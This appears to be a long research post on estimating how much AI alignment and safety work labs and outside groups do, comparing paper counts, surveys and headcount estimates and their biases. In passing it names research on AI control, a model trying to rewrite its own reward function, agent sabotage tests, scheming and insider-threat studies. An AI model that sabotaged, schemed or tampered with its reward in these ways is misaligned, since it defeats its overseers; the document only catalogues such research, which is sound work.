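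An outsider could estimate q by checking how often a search finds teams known to exist. Ornithologists did this with white-headed vultures. According to *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation*, an observer had about a 21% chance of detecting the birds on a visit to an occupied breeding territory, so it takes about 13 empty visits to be 95% confident that a territory is vacant. For labs, the outsider would need a list of teams confirmed to exist by other means and a count of how many published anything in the period. Even a list of ten would be better than a guess, though the teams that outsiders have heard of probably publish more than the others.

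### Errors that run the other way

Counts can also include effort that isn't there. The formula then needs another term, for people or papers that the count records by mistake.

The most common mistake is probably to count everyone with a safety label as working full time on alignment. OpenAI's mission alignment team had six or seven members before the company dissolved it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disuelve el equipo que velaba por la seguridad de sus sistemas* (2026). Infobae says the team developed methods to make AI follow human intentions, which is alignment work in the narrow sense. It says the team also served as the company's conscience, asking whether it was right to launch certain technologies. That second role may be valuable, but it isn't technical research, so an outsider who counted the team as seven FTEs of alignment research would have overcounted by an unknown amount.

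Joint papers inflate a count in a different way. When people from a lab and two universities write a paper together, a count that gives each institution full credit turns one paper into three. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) calls this full counting and describes fractional counting as an alternative, in which each institution could get a third of a paper. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which compares universities, prefers fractional counting mainly because full counting counts joint papers more than once. Full counting will overstate the output of agendas on which labs and universities often collaborate. Fractional counting removes the duplicates but still doesn't measure labour, since a university's third may have been one conversation or most of the experiments.

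Teams that have closed can stay in a count for years because old web pages, profiles and surveys still mention them, and they are hard to remove accurately. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. Adding those teams to an old entry for Preparedness may count the same people twice, but deleting the entry without looking for its staff elsewhere may miss them all. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also merged its safety and research organisations under one vice-president in July, so its team names may now be a poorer guide to who does safety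 work.

These errors partly offset the hidden work in the total, but they can make comparisons between agendas less accurate. In the invented example, suppose the count of A also includes 15 people with safety titles who do something else. The counted total for all three agendas rises from 243 to 258, which is closer to the real 380. But A's count is now 163 while B's is still 70, so the comparison that the funder cares about is less accurate. Overcounting mostly affects agendas with recognisable names and public teams, while hidden work mostly affects the others, so the two errors will often widen the same gap.

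### Reporting a range

An outsider who has a count and a rough idea of the visible share can reverse the formula to estimate real effort, dividing the lab effort found by the visible share and then adding outside effort. Since the visible share is uncertain, the estimate should be a range. Here are the three invented agendas again, as they might look to an outsider who doesn't know the true shares.

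| Agenda | Outside FTEs | Lab FTEs found | Plausible visible share | Range for real effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 48 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 153 to 180 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 100 to 340 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 27 to 40 |

With these ranges, the outsider can say that C is the smallest but not whether A or B is the largest. A single best guess for B would hide that uncertainty.

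Ranges like B's are lopsided because dividing by a small number gives a large one. Epidemiologists routinely publish such ranges. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections* estimated that South Australia had 815 community cases of infection with one dangerous group of *E. coli* for every 100 reported, with an interval from 330 to 7,514. Leaving out the upper end would overstate how precisely the number was known.

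Dividing by the visible share also magnifies counting errors. If the share is 0.2, each person wrongly counted as working on B at a lab adds five people to the estimate, so duplicates and mislabelled staff have to be removed before dividing.

Separate visible shares for different kinds of work are usually better than one combined share. The Australian researchers separated cases by severity, because about one in two severe cases reached the official figures but only about one in 150 mild ones did. B's visible share of 0.2 could come from 30 people on research projects with a visible share of 0.8 and 120 people on product work with a visible share of 0.05. A former employee might be able to give a decent estimate of either figure in an interview, but few people could guess the combined share. The combined share would also change whenever staff moved from research to product work, even if the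 lab's publication rules stayed the same.

Any estimate of the visible share needs a date, because the share can change. British health officials still use a study from 2007–2009 to estimate actual stomach infections from reported ones. For norovirus, the ratio was one case in the national figures for every 288 in the community, according to *Critical Review on the Public Health Impact of Norovirus Contamination in Shellfish* (Hassard, Sharp and colleagues, 2017). *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community* (Rowland, Sexton and colleagues, 2026) is measuring the ratios again, partly because people now seek medical advice in different ways and fewer cases may reach the records. It follows households week by week and compares the results with the official data. Nobody outside the labs can follow alignment researchers like that, and publication rules can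 change within a year or two. A visible share estimated before Google DeepMind tightened its rules in 2025 may therefore already be too high.

The method fails when the count of lab effort is zero, because zero divided by any visible share is still zero. The upper end of the range then has to come from the zero-papers formula, and its assumptions should be stated with the result. For the search described earlier, an outsider could write, "We found no papers. The lab could still have a team of up to about 23 researchers if it releases a tenth of its papers, or a larger team if it blocks the whole topic."

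## Counting published papers

People usually compare the labs' safety research by counting papers. In October 2024, Stein-Perlman described this as the state of the art, perhaps supplemented by asking friends for their impressions. He also called it crude, because a count doesn't reflect how good the papers are and sometimes leaves out valuable work that never became a paper.

He was introducing the survey by Delaney and colleagues, which covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Its figures are out of date, because that period ended more than two years ago and at least one category that had no papers then now has some. But Delaney and colleagues released their data and code, so other people could check the count, and their findings apply to newer counts too.

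### The 2024 survey

Delaney and colleagues settled on eleven categories of work, using existing research agendas and taxonomies and advice from several experts. They then looked for papers from the period that were relevant to safe AI development and strongly connected to one of the three labs, meaning that the lab had put the paper on its website or the first author had listed the lab as an affiliation. For Google, they counted only DeepMind until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups. A 2022 paper from Google Brain therefore doesn't count, but a 2024 paper by the same people could.

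Delaney and colleagues searched each company's website by hand and wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers often post their papers. The program kept papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. The team reviewed the results, used titles and abstracts to put each paper in the best-fitting category, and checked its choices with a language model.

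The first version of the survey had 61 papers. After correcting an error in their code, they had 80.

| Category | Papers, first version | Papers, corrected | Share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 8 | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 2 | 3 | 4% |
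| Safety by design | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last category, usually shortened to "control", covers ways to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Safety by design is research into ways to build AI that might be fundamentally safer than today's deep learning.

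The first version listed no papers on unlearning, apparently because of a bug. A reader might have concluded that the labs were ignoring the subject or keeping their work on it secret. The correction added 19 papers, more than half of them on human feedback, so interpretability's share fell from 28% to 24% even though it gained two papers.

Even the corrected figure for unlearning depends on what was counted, and broader criteria would have made unlearning look less neglected. AI companies had also published research on removing individuals' personal data from models, which Delaney and colleagues left out because it had less to do with large-scale risks. Google DeepMind had run a competition for new unlearning methods that drew entries from more than a thousand teams.

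The counts for the smallest categories are also sensitive to how people sort individual papers. Delaney and colleagues note that an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function belongs partly to power-seeking and partly to model organisms. Model organisms had only one paper, so adding another would have doubled the count.

Human feedback has so many papers partly because the category is broad. It combines RLHF, which was already improving commercial chatbots, with debate and iterated amplification, which trains a stronger model on examples from a person helped by many copies of a trusted model. The table doesn't show how the 31 papers are divided among these three approaches.

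Delaney and colleagues left out unpublished research and anything a lab released in a form other than a paper. They called this "potentially a significant limitation" and analysed the companies' incentives partly to compensate for it.

### What one researcher found missing

Arthur Conmy, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, reported that the survey missed about half of the company's output in that field. In his comment under Stein-Perlman's post, he listed three missing papers and two blog posts, which he considered comparable to the updates from Anthropic's Circuits team that the survey had counted. He also listed two papers that fit a looser definition of interpretability. He thought this was fair because the survey had defined human feedback very loosely, counting almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something.

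Seven items could change the survey's results because its counts were small. The first version included 17 interpretability papers, 12 from Anthropic and five from Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Adding all seven of Conmy's items would have reduced Anthropic's share from about 70% to half. So Anthropic may have appeared to dominate interpretability partly because the search was better at finding its work.

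Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had found most of the missing papers, because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add the papers, since correcting one company's record after a tip would make the comparison with the other two inconsistent. On the blog posts, he said the survey had included Anthropic's updates because Anthropic's website presented them as a paper, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as one.

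These are reasonable decisions, because a count needs rules that someone else could apply. But applying the same rule to every lab doesn't make the comparison fair if one lab calls its research updates papers and another posts similar updates on a forum. Asking someone at each lab for missing work before finishing the count would also have been consistent, and would probably have caught most of Conmy's examples.

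Conmy also complained that the data mislabelled two papers as interpretability, but he had been looking at labels suggested by a language model. Delaney and colleagues had already moved one paper to safety by design and the other to human feedback.

Conmy checked only one area at one lab. The search probably missed a larger share of papers in some categories than in others, because searching by title works better for some topics. This would distort the percentages as well as the totals, whereas missing half of the papers in every category would make the totals too low but leave the percentages about right.

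Another commenter under Stein-Perlman's post took the survey as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the top labs, because the number of papers was tiny compared with everything researchers had posted on arXiv over the same period. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on control, replied that counting papers was not a good strategy. He still thought outside research was competitive with the labs' and had probably produced more safety progress in total.

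### Why the multi-agent zero was misleading

Google DeepMind had already published relevant work on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues describe some of it in the same report where they count zero papers in that category. DeepMind researchers had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation when several AI systems interact. DeepMind employees had also contributed to papers on norms and cooperation.

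The survey's rules excluded this work for mundane reasons. Some papers had a first author from outside DeepMind, some had no link on the company's website, and titles such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. The original Melting Pot paper, from 2021, was also too early to be counted.

The papers were public, and anyone who knew the subject could have found them. Delaney and colleagues wrote that the zero "underrepresents how much work AI companies are doing", but readers who saw only the summary table would have missed this caveat. An outsider should check whether a search can find the relevant public papers before using a zero from it to estimate how large a hidden team could be.

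The count for control was probably zero simply because the agenda was new. The main paper that Delaney and colleagues used to explain it first appeared in December 2023, about seven months before their search period ended. By late 2025, Arb Research had named all three labs among the groups working on control. Its list of Anthropic's output included SHADE-Arena, which tests whether AI agents can carry out sabotage and whether monitors can catch them. A funder who still relied on the 2024 table would think the labs had published nothing on control.

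### Does falling publication mean falling work?

Strauss and colleagues counted papers on a much larger scale, drawing their 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of the data came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI and also used some of the data from the 2024 survey. For these two companies, they counted research blog posts but left out system cards.

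Strauss and colleagues used a form of fractional counting that divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so OpenAI received half a paper if two of a paper's four authors worked there. They counted authors with several affiliations towards only one, choosing one of the eleven companies and universities in their study whenever they could. The adjustment reduced the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. This method suits joint work better than the first-author rule, which gives a lab either full credit for a paper or none.

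Strauss and colleagues also counted citations, which give a very different picture of the labs. After the adjustment, OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI and Carnegie Mellon University had 878, but each had a little over 17,000 citations. Counting only papers therefore makes OpenAI look marginal, even though its work was cited about as often as a major research university's. We can't tell from either number how many people did the work.

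They found some evidence that published research on generative AI fell across many institutions between 2023 and 2024. Apart from Meta, whose website they hadn't searched, the fall was steepest at Google DeepMind. They suggested that the company was holding papers back or had moved people to Gemini.

OpenAlex may have been slow to add the newest papers, which could explain part of the fall. Output on generative AI also dropped noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial model to protect. A real decline at these three leading universities would be strange, because the rest of the field was publishing more. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 10,736 papers at ten AI conferences in 2023 and 14,513 in 2024.

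A slow database wouldn't by itself explain why Google DeepMind's output fell more than the universities' did. But "Google DeepMind" in these figures means Google and DeepMind combined, so some of the fall could have happened elsewhere in Google. Strauss and colleagues also added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from DeepMind's. DeepMind's interpretability team has published some of its results as progress updates on a forum. If other DeepMind teams had started doing the same, the count would have fallen even if the lab was releasing just as much research.

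The fall also covers all of Google's generative AI papers, so it is weak evidence of a fall in the company's alignment work. Within safety research, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' published work on alignment and on testing had accelerated. That result combines five companies, so Google DeepMind's alignment papers could still have declined, but the data don't show that they did.

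Even if Google DeepMind had published fewer alignment papers, a funder would still want to know whether it was doing less alignment work. A count that stayed low for years would rule out a temporary embargo as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the lab had blocked papers, moved the research into Gemini, or stopped it.

### The 2025 lists of outputs

Arb Research counted blog posts and other releases as well as papers, for the year from 30 November 2024. According to *Methodology*, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research. They used software to narrow these down, then went through what remained by hand.

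Searching by researcher as well as by keyword should find papers like the ones Conmy missed in the earlier survey. The team also contacted people working on most of the agendas that seemed to have no output, and asked 50 technical researchers to review the parts they knew. Even so, *Methodology* says the omission of a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

Arb Research lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Its entry for xAI lists none. The lists are useful for finding what a lab has released on a subject, but the totals are a poor basis for comparing how much work the labs did.

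One reason is that almost anything can count as an output. OpenAI's list includes a new edition of its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy for managing risk, as well as a paper on how misalignment spreads from one task to others and what seems to be the company's own article about the same research. When Anthropic and OpenAI jointly evaluated their models, both published findings, so each company's list gained an item. Anthropic's list has major interpretability papers alongside an announcement of open-source tools. A 60-page system card may contain more safety research than several of these items combined.

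The totals are also hard to compare over time. The whole review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. According to *Methodology*, it grew because the field had grown and the team had searched harder. Nobody can use these totals to measure the field's growth without knowing how much of the increase came from the extra searching.

### Safety papers at conferences

A count of conference papers avoids this problem, because each conference publishes a full list of the papers it accepted. In 2026, an online tracker covered three of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 onwards. Its makers used a language model to classify all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, and the model labelled 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

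In a study published in November 2026, Silva tested whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. The study covered 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found no safety paper whose abstract named Black communities. To identify the safety papers, Silva used a language model to pick out 3,172 candidates, and a second pass kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal. Silva counted research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and left out more general work on reliability.

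The total depends substantially on that second pass. Another language model repeated the pass on a sample and agreed with the original model on 85% of papers, which is only moderate agreement by a standard measure that corrects for chance. A person reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

Here are the results for four agendas, next to those from the 2024 survey:

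| Agenda | Three labs, 2022–2024 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Control | 0 | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The two conference counts overlap heavily and used language models from the same family, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also differ on details, with the tracker finding more than twice as many multi-agent papers as Silva did, at fewer conferences. Papers accepted in 2026 may explain part of the difference.

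Most of these papers have little to do with the frontier labs. The tracker's makers found a connection to a known safety organisation or funder in only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text they could get. More interpretability papers at these conferences would mostly show that universities were doing more interpretability research.

But the tracker does help show how much the first-author rule misses, which the 2024 survey left open. Google DeepMind was the main organisation behind 42 of the safety papers, but its staff were authors on 107, so they contributed to about 65 that someone else led. The first-author rule would exclude most of those 65 unless the company had posted them on its website. Counting all 107 in full would exaggerate DeepMind's effort, since on some of them one employee may have advised a group of students. OpenAI staff were authors on 74 safety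 papers and Anthropic staff on 51. The tracker's makers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations.

Silva sorted papers by topic, method, evidence and the harms they mentioned. These categories describe what the conferences publish but don't separate the labs' contribution from everyone else's.

Both counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and company reports. Silva excluded the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks too, which probably removed some papers on evaluations. These exclusions matter for Silva's finding that control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks the field cites in its public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers.

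Even if that is true of these conferences, the labs do work on such risks. Arb Research's lists for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include at least seven outputs on deception, sabotage or stealth from a single year. One is OpenAI's test of training meant to stop models from scheming, and another is Anthropic's study of models acting as insider threats. Some of these may also have appeared at a conference, and Silva might have classified a few differently. Still, a lab that wants its results out quickly can post them on its own website without waiting for reviewers.

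### What a paper count can tell an outsider

A paper is good evidence that somebody worked on its subject. One DeepMind paper on multi-agent safety is enough to show that the lab has done some work on the topic. A count can also track what researchers publish, as long as the counting rules and the places searched stay the same. The growth of safety research at the main conferences is far too large to be an accident of classification. Interpretability makes up a large share of the published work in every count here, despite their different rules, so an outsider can be fairly confident that there are many papers on it.

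Paper counts are much less reliable for comparing labs, because labs differ in what they call a paper, where they post it and how often they let outsiders lead joint projects. An outsider who compares them anyway should at least have someone from each lab look for missing work, as Conmy did for interpretability.

Paper counts are worst at measuring labour. In the 2025 review, Arb Research lists 18 outputs under unlearning and 18 under its two entries for iterative alignment during training (2 for the initial stage and 16 for post-training). But its rough staffing estimates are 10 to 50 FTEs for unlearning and more than 500 for iterative alignment. Even if only a fifth of those 500 FTEs were alignment work, that would still be twice the highest estimate for unlearning.

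## Counting people from team pages and profiles

A researcher who publishes nothing still has an employer and often a public profile, so counting people should find some of the work that a paper count misses. For example, Google DeepMind's amplified oversight group looks for ways that weak supervisors can oversee strong AI systems. It spends most of its effort on debate experiments that it has not published yet, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. A count of recent papers would underestimate this work, but a list of the group's members would at least show that the group has staff.

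Stephen McAleese tried to count the whole field this way in 2025. He arrived at about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, twice his 2022 estimate, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His technical figure covers more than alignment, since it includes people who protect AI systems from attack or misuse.

### How McAleese reached 600

McAleese first looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. His technical list had 70 rows, including frontier labs, university groups and people working alone.

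He then looked at each organisation's website, team page and LinkedIn, the work it had produced and the people associated with that work. He used these to estimate its number of FTEs, which he described as "an intuitive guess". He left out three groups that had closed and added up the rest. The total is 604 in one version of his post and 620 in another.

In the version that adds up to 620, Anthropic has 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15, for a total of 85, or about 14% of the field. METR has 31, which would make it slightly larger than Google DeepMind's whole safety effort and about twice the size of OpenAI's.

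When someone asked about the low lab numbers, McAleese said he had worked partly from the labs' research agendas and outputs, and had included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. His lab figures therefore share a weakness with paper counts, so the two are not independent evidence about the same lab.

McAleese also put each organisation in a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs went under interpretability, where they make up about a third of that category's total. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers went under "Misc technical AI safety research" with their colleagues. The control category contains only two small organisations with 11 FTEs between them, although all three labs work on control. So even if McAleese's total were right, a funder couldn't use his categories to tell which agendas are short of people.

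McAleese's growth figures have a different problem, because he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. He therefore counted 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind for every year since its founding in 2010. One commenter, who had been around in 2015, thought his figure of about 50 for the whole field that year was too high and would have guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to his assumption.

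The same assumption hides recent hiring. Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but McAleese's data shows no growth in that team. His estimate that the field grows by 21% a year therefore measures how quickly people start new organisations and leaves out hiring by existing ones.

### What insiders corrected

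Several commenters corrected individual rows. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley, called McAleese's figure of 10 FTEs for the centre a major undercount and estimated 18. He added that the centre's website was an imperfect guide too, because some of the people listed there don't work on AI safety.

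A correction to the non-technical list suggested an overcount instead. McAleese had given the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very powerful AI. Someone else noticed that the technical list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said this was a mistake and promised to remove a row.

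These errors are large even though neither centre has much reason to hide its headcount. One figure was too low by almost half and the other about four times too high. The errors partly cancel out in a total but would matter a lot to anyone comparing two organisations. The labs should be harder to estimate than either centre, because they are much bigger and most of their staff do something other than safety.

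The researcher from CHAI made a more basic objection, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and so left out everyone who does safety research somewhere that doesn't use the label. He knew of such people in universities and expected there were others elsewhere. He also thought many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese accepted the main point and said his count would miss, for example, a researcher who splits their time between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods.

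That describes much of the work inside a lab. McAleese separately acknowledged that many lab staff might sometimes work on safety and add significantly to the real FTE figure, but he had no way to estimate how many.

### Does the history of revisions reveal the undercount?

One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016. By 2025, he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese keeps noticing people who have already been in the field for years. If this pattern continues, the real number today is probably 50 to 100% higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

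The argument is clever because it uses one person's past mistakes to predict his current one. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and also changed his model. The old model assumed that an organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. For a group founded in 2015 that had 10 people in 2025, the old model gives 2 people in 2016 and the new one gives 10, so the estimate for that year rises by eight even though nobody found any more researchers.

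Comparing McAleese's 2022 estimate with the later sizes of organisations that already existed then removes most of the effect of the model. In 2022 he estimated that the field had 300 technical FTEs. In his 2025 list, the organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to between about 370 and 400 FTEs, depending on which Apart Research row is wrong. If they haven't shrunk overall, his 2022 figure missed at most a third as many people as it counted, which is well short of 50 to 100%. Some of that gap must be hiring since then.

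But the test only detects the kind of mistake that McAleese later corrected, which was mostly overlooking organisations. An engineer who was working on honesty in a post-training team in 2022, and still is, appears in neither list and so doesn't affect the revision. The commenter's range could still be right, but it would need other evidence.

### Adding the post-training staff

Arb Research's 2025 review, published a few months after McAleese's estimate, suggests how many such people there might be. Its rough figure of more than 500 FTEs for iterative alignment is nearly as large as McAleese's total for the whole technical field.

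Nobody outside the labs knows how much of this labour is alignment, so the table below shows McAleese's total of 620 with different fractions of 500 FTEs added. The last column counts as lab staff everyone added, plus the 85 people he had already counted at the three labs.

| Part of the post-training work that counts | FTEs added | Total for the field | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 620 | 14% |
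| A tenth | 50 | 670 | 20% |
| A fifth | 100 | 720 | 26% |
| Half | 250 | 870 | 39% |
| All | 500 | 1,120 | 52% |

Counting a fifth of the post-training work raises the total by 16%, which is probably within the error of McAleese's guesses, but it nearly doubles the labs' share. Readers can mostly ignore this problem if they only want to know whether the field has hundreds or thousands of people, but not if they want to know how much of the work happens inside labs.

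The table is only a rough guide. Arb Research wrote "more than" 500, so the additions could be larger, and some of the people may already be counted among the 85.

Arb Research's staffing figures are least informative for the agendas that labs work on most. It gives 3 full-time equivalents for the Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a small mathematical research programme, and 1 to 5 for an approach to AI safety modelled on the brain. Agendas that labs share with outsiders get much wider ranges, such as 5 to 50 for control and 10 to 100 for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Arb Research gives no separate staffing figures for the four agendas it describes as funded by "most of the industry", or in its entries for the labs themselves.

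Anyone can count the members of a three-person project, and its founder will probably answer an email. But a reader who treats missing headcounts for lab teams as zeros, or skips them, will get the impression that small independent agendas make up most of the field.

Arb Research's review offers one check on McAleese's lab figures. If Anthropic had 40 safety FTEs spread across the thirteen safety teams the review lists, the average team would have had about three people. Some teams may overlap, or do work that McAleese wouldn't count as technical, but three is still suspiciously few.

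Other people leave out these doubts when they use the number. A policy note first written for the French administration took McAleese's 1,100 technical and non-technical FTEs, added 150, and reported 1,250 "safety researchers" worldwide. Nearly half of the 1,100 did policy, advocacy or other non-technical work. The added 150 included 100 at the UK AI Security Institute, where McAleese had already counted 75.

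The note treats its safety figures as an upper limit on the resources going into alignment, since alignment is only one part of safety. They would be an upper limit if the count were complete. The note then compares the 1,250 with more than 17,000 employees at frontier companies. The post-training staff are all among the 17,000 but mostly missing from the 1,250, so the comparison makes the gap look wider than it is. The gap would still be very wide if the 1,250 included all 500 of them.

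### What the labs say about their own teams

In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson reported that frontier AI labs had declined to give her staffing figures. She had then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

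Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure from about six months earlier. It counted another 254 across Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. McAleese's combined figure for Google DeepMind and OpenAI was 45, and his list did not include xAI.

Anthropic is unlikely to have tripled its safety staff in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from whom each count included. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure or prevent them from worsening users' mental health. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programmes, who are paid for reporting flaws and may not be employees. If we replace McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373, his total for the field rises from 620 to about 908, which is inside the range the commenter inferred from the revisions. This agreement means little because the two calculations cover different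 kinds of people.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing.

Anthropic's objection is plausible because a search of profiles easily misses engineers who never mention safety, although a lab has an obvious reason to dispute a number that makes it look careless, and Anthropic could have settled the matter by giving a better one. Glass.ai tried to allow for such omissions by including some people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". According to Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team thinks of the role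 it is hiring for as "member of technical staff". A profile with that title doesn't show whether its owner works on debate or on making the model faster.

Labs sometimes give figures for individual teams, as OpenAI did for the mission alignment team it dissolved. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson said the members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company but couldn't say where. An outsider who wanted to keep counting them would not have known which teams to check.

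The most useful statement about Google DeepMind dates from August 2024, when someone asked how large its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were. A member of the group replied that any number between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. That range left out people working on the safety of current products or on robustness to deliberate attacks.

McAleese's figure of 30 for September 2025 is at the bottom of that range, even though it is for a year later and he defined the field more broadly. If the group had grown by another 37% in that year, it would have had between 41 and 69 people, so the commenter who said "40+" was probably closer. Growth may have slowed, though, since a summary of an interview with Rohin Shah, who leads the team, described Google DeepMind in December 2025 as hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

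In February 2025 Shah wrote that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's had probably been similar in size to his own until people began to leave. McAleese's ranking matches this, but the difference between 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind is not substantial. If Google DeepMind really had 40 or more, Anthropic's figure should have been well above 40.

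### Why one team has several sizes

The boundary that the Google DeepMind researcher mentioned has since moved. In early 2025, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team covered both AGI alignment and frontier safety (assessing and limiting severe risks from Google's models). In an outline posted that December, g-leech (2025) listed frontier safety under a separate heading, along with research on control and tests of models' alignment. There is also a group called Gemini Safety. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, frontier safety work was spread over "a huge number of teams across Google".

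A count of only the AGI safety team at each of these dates might show it shrinking while the company did more safety work. A count of everyone on the teams involved in frontier safety would overstate the effort, because many of those people presumably spend most of their time on other things. Both counts are defensible, but the second could easily be several times the first.

The work inside the team has changed too. Shah told Robert Wiblin, in a podcast recorded in December 2025, that his team had plenty of ideas and that the harder part was putting them into Gemini without damaging something else. He said he increasingly needed software engineers who were happy to do the obvious thing and get it working. Some of the team now works closely with Gemini's own engineers to change how the company trains its models. A headcount of the safety team leaves out those engineers, even when they spend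 as much time on a change as the safety team does.

Some of the lab's effort goes into research done outside the company. In early 2025, about ten members of the team were spending substantial time mentoring outside researchers. Over the previous year they had supervised around 50 people, who produced about 25 papers. McAleese would have recorded the mentors at Google DeepMind and the researchers wherever they were based, if he found them. This is fine for a total headcount, but a funder who sees an independent group working on a topic may not realise that a lab is already supplying the ideas and some of the supervision.

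Counting a team also doesn't show how it divides its time between agendas. Shah wrote in 2025 that he generally didn't assign people to topics. Team members could choose their own projects if they could convince him the work might help and could find enough collaborators. So five people could move from interpretability to monitoring in a month without any change to their titles, their manager or the team page. An outsider probably wouldn't learn of the move until the papers came out.

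### Work done by AI agents

All these counts rest on the assumption that people do the work, which was safe when McAleese made his first estimate in 2022 but is becoming less safe.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine AI agents, all copies of its model Claude, worked in parallel on the same open-ended safety research project. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared findings on a common forum and tried again. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the measured performance gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computation. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

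These are Anthropic's own figures, for a single task. The task also came with a score that the agents could try to improve, which much alignment research lacks. It is hard to imagine, for example, an equally clean score for the quality of a new theory of deception.

If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours in total and closed about four times as much of the gap, so the researchers may have done better per hour. However, the last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first. The agents had the advantage of being cheap, at about $22.50 an hour, and nine of them could work at once. Running without a break, they would have needed less than four days.

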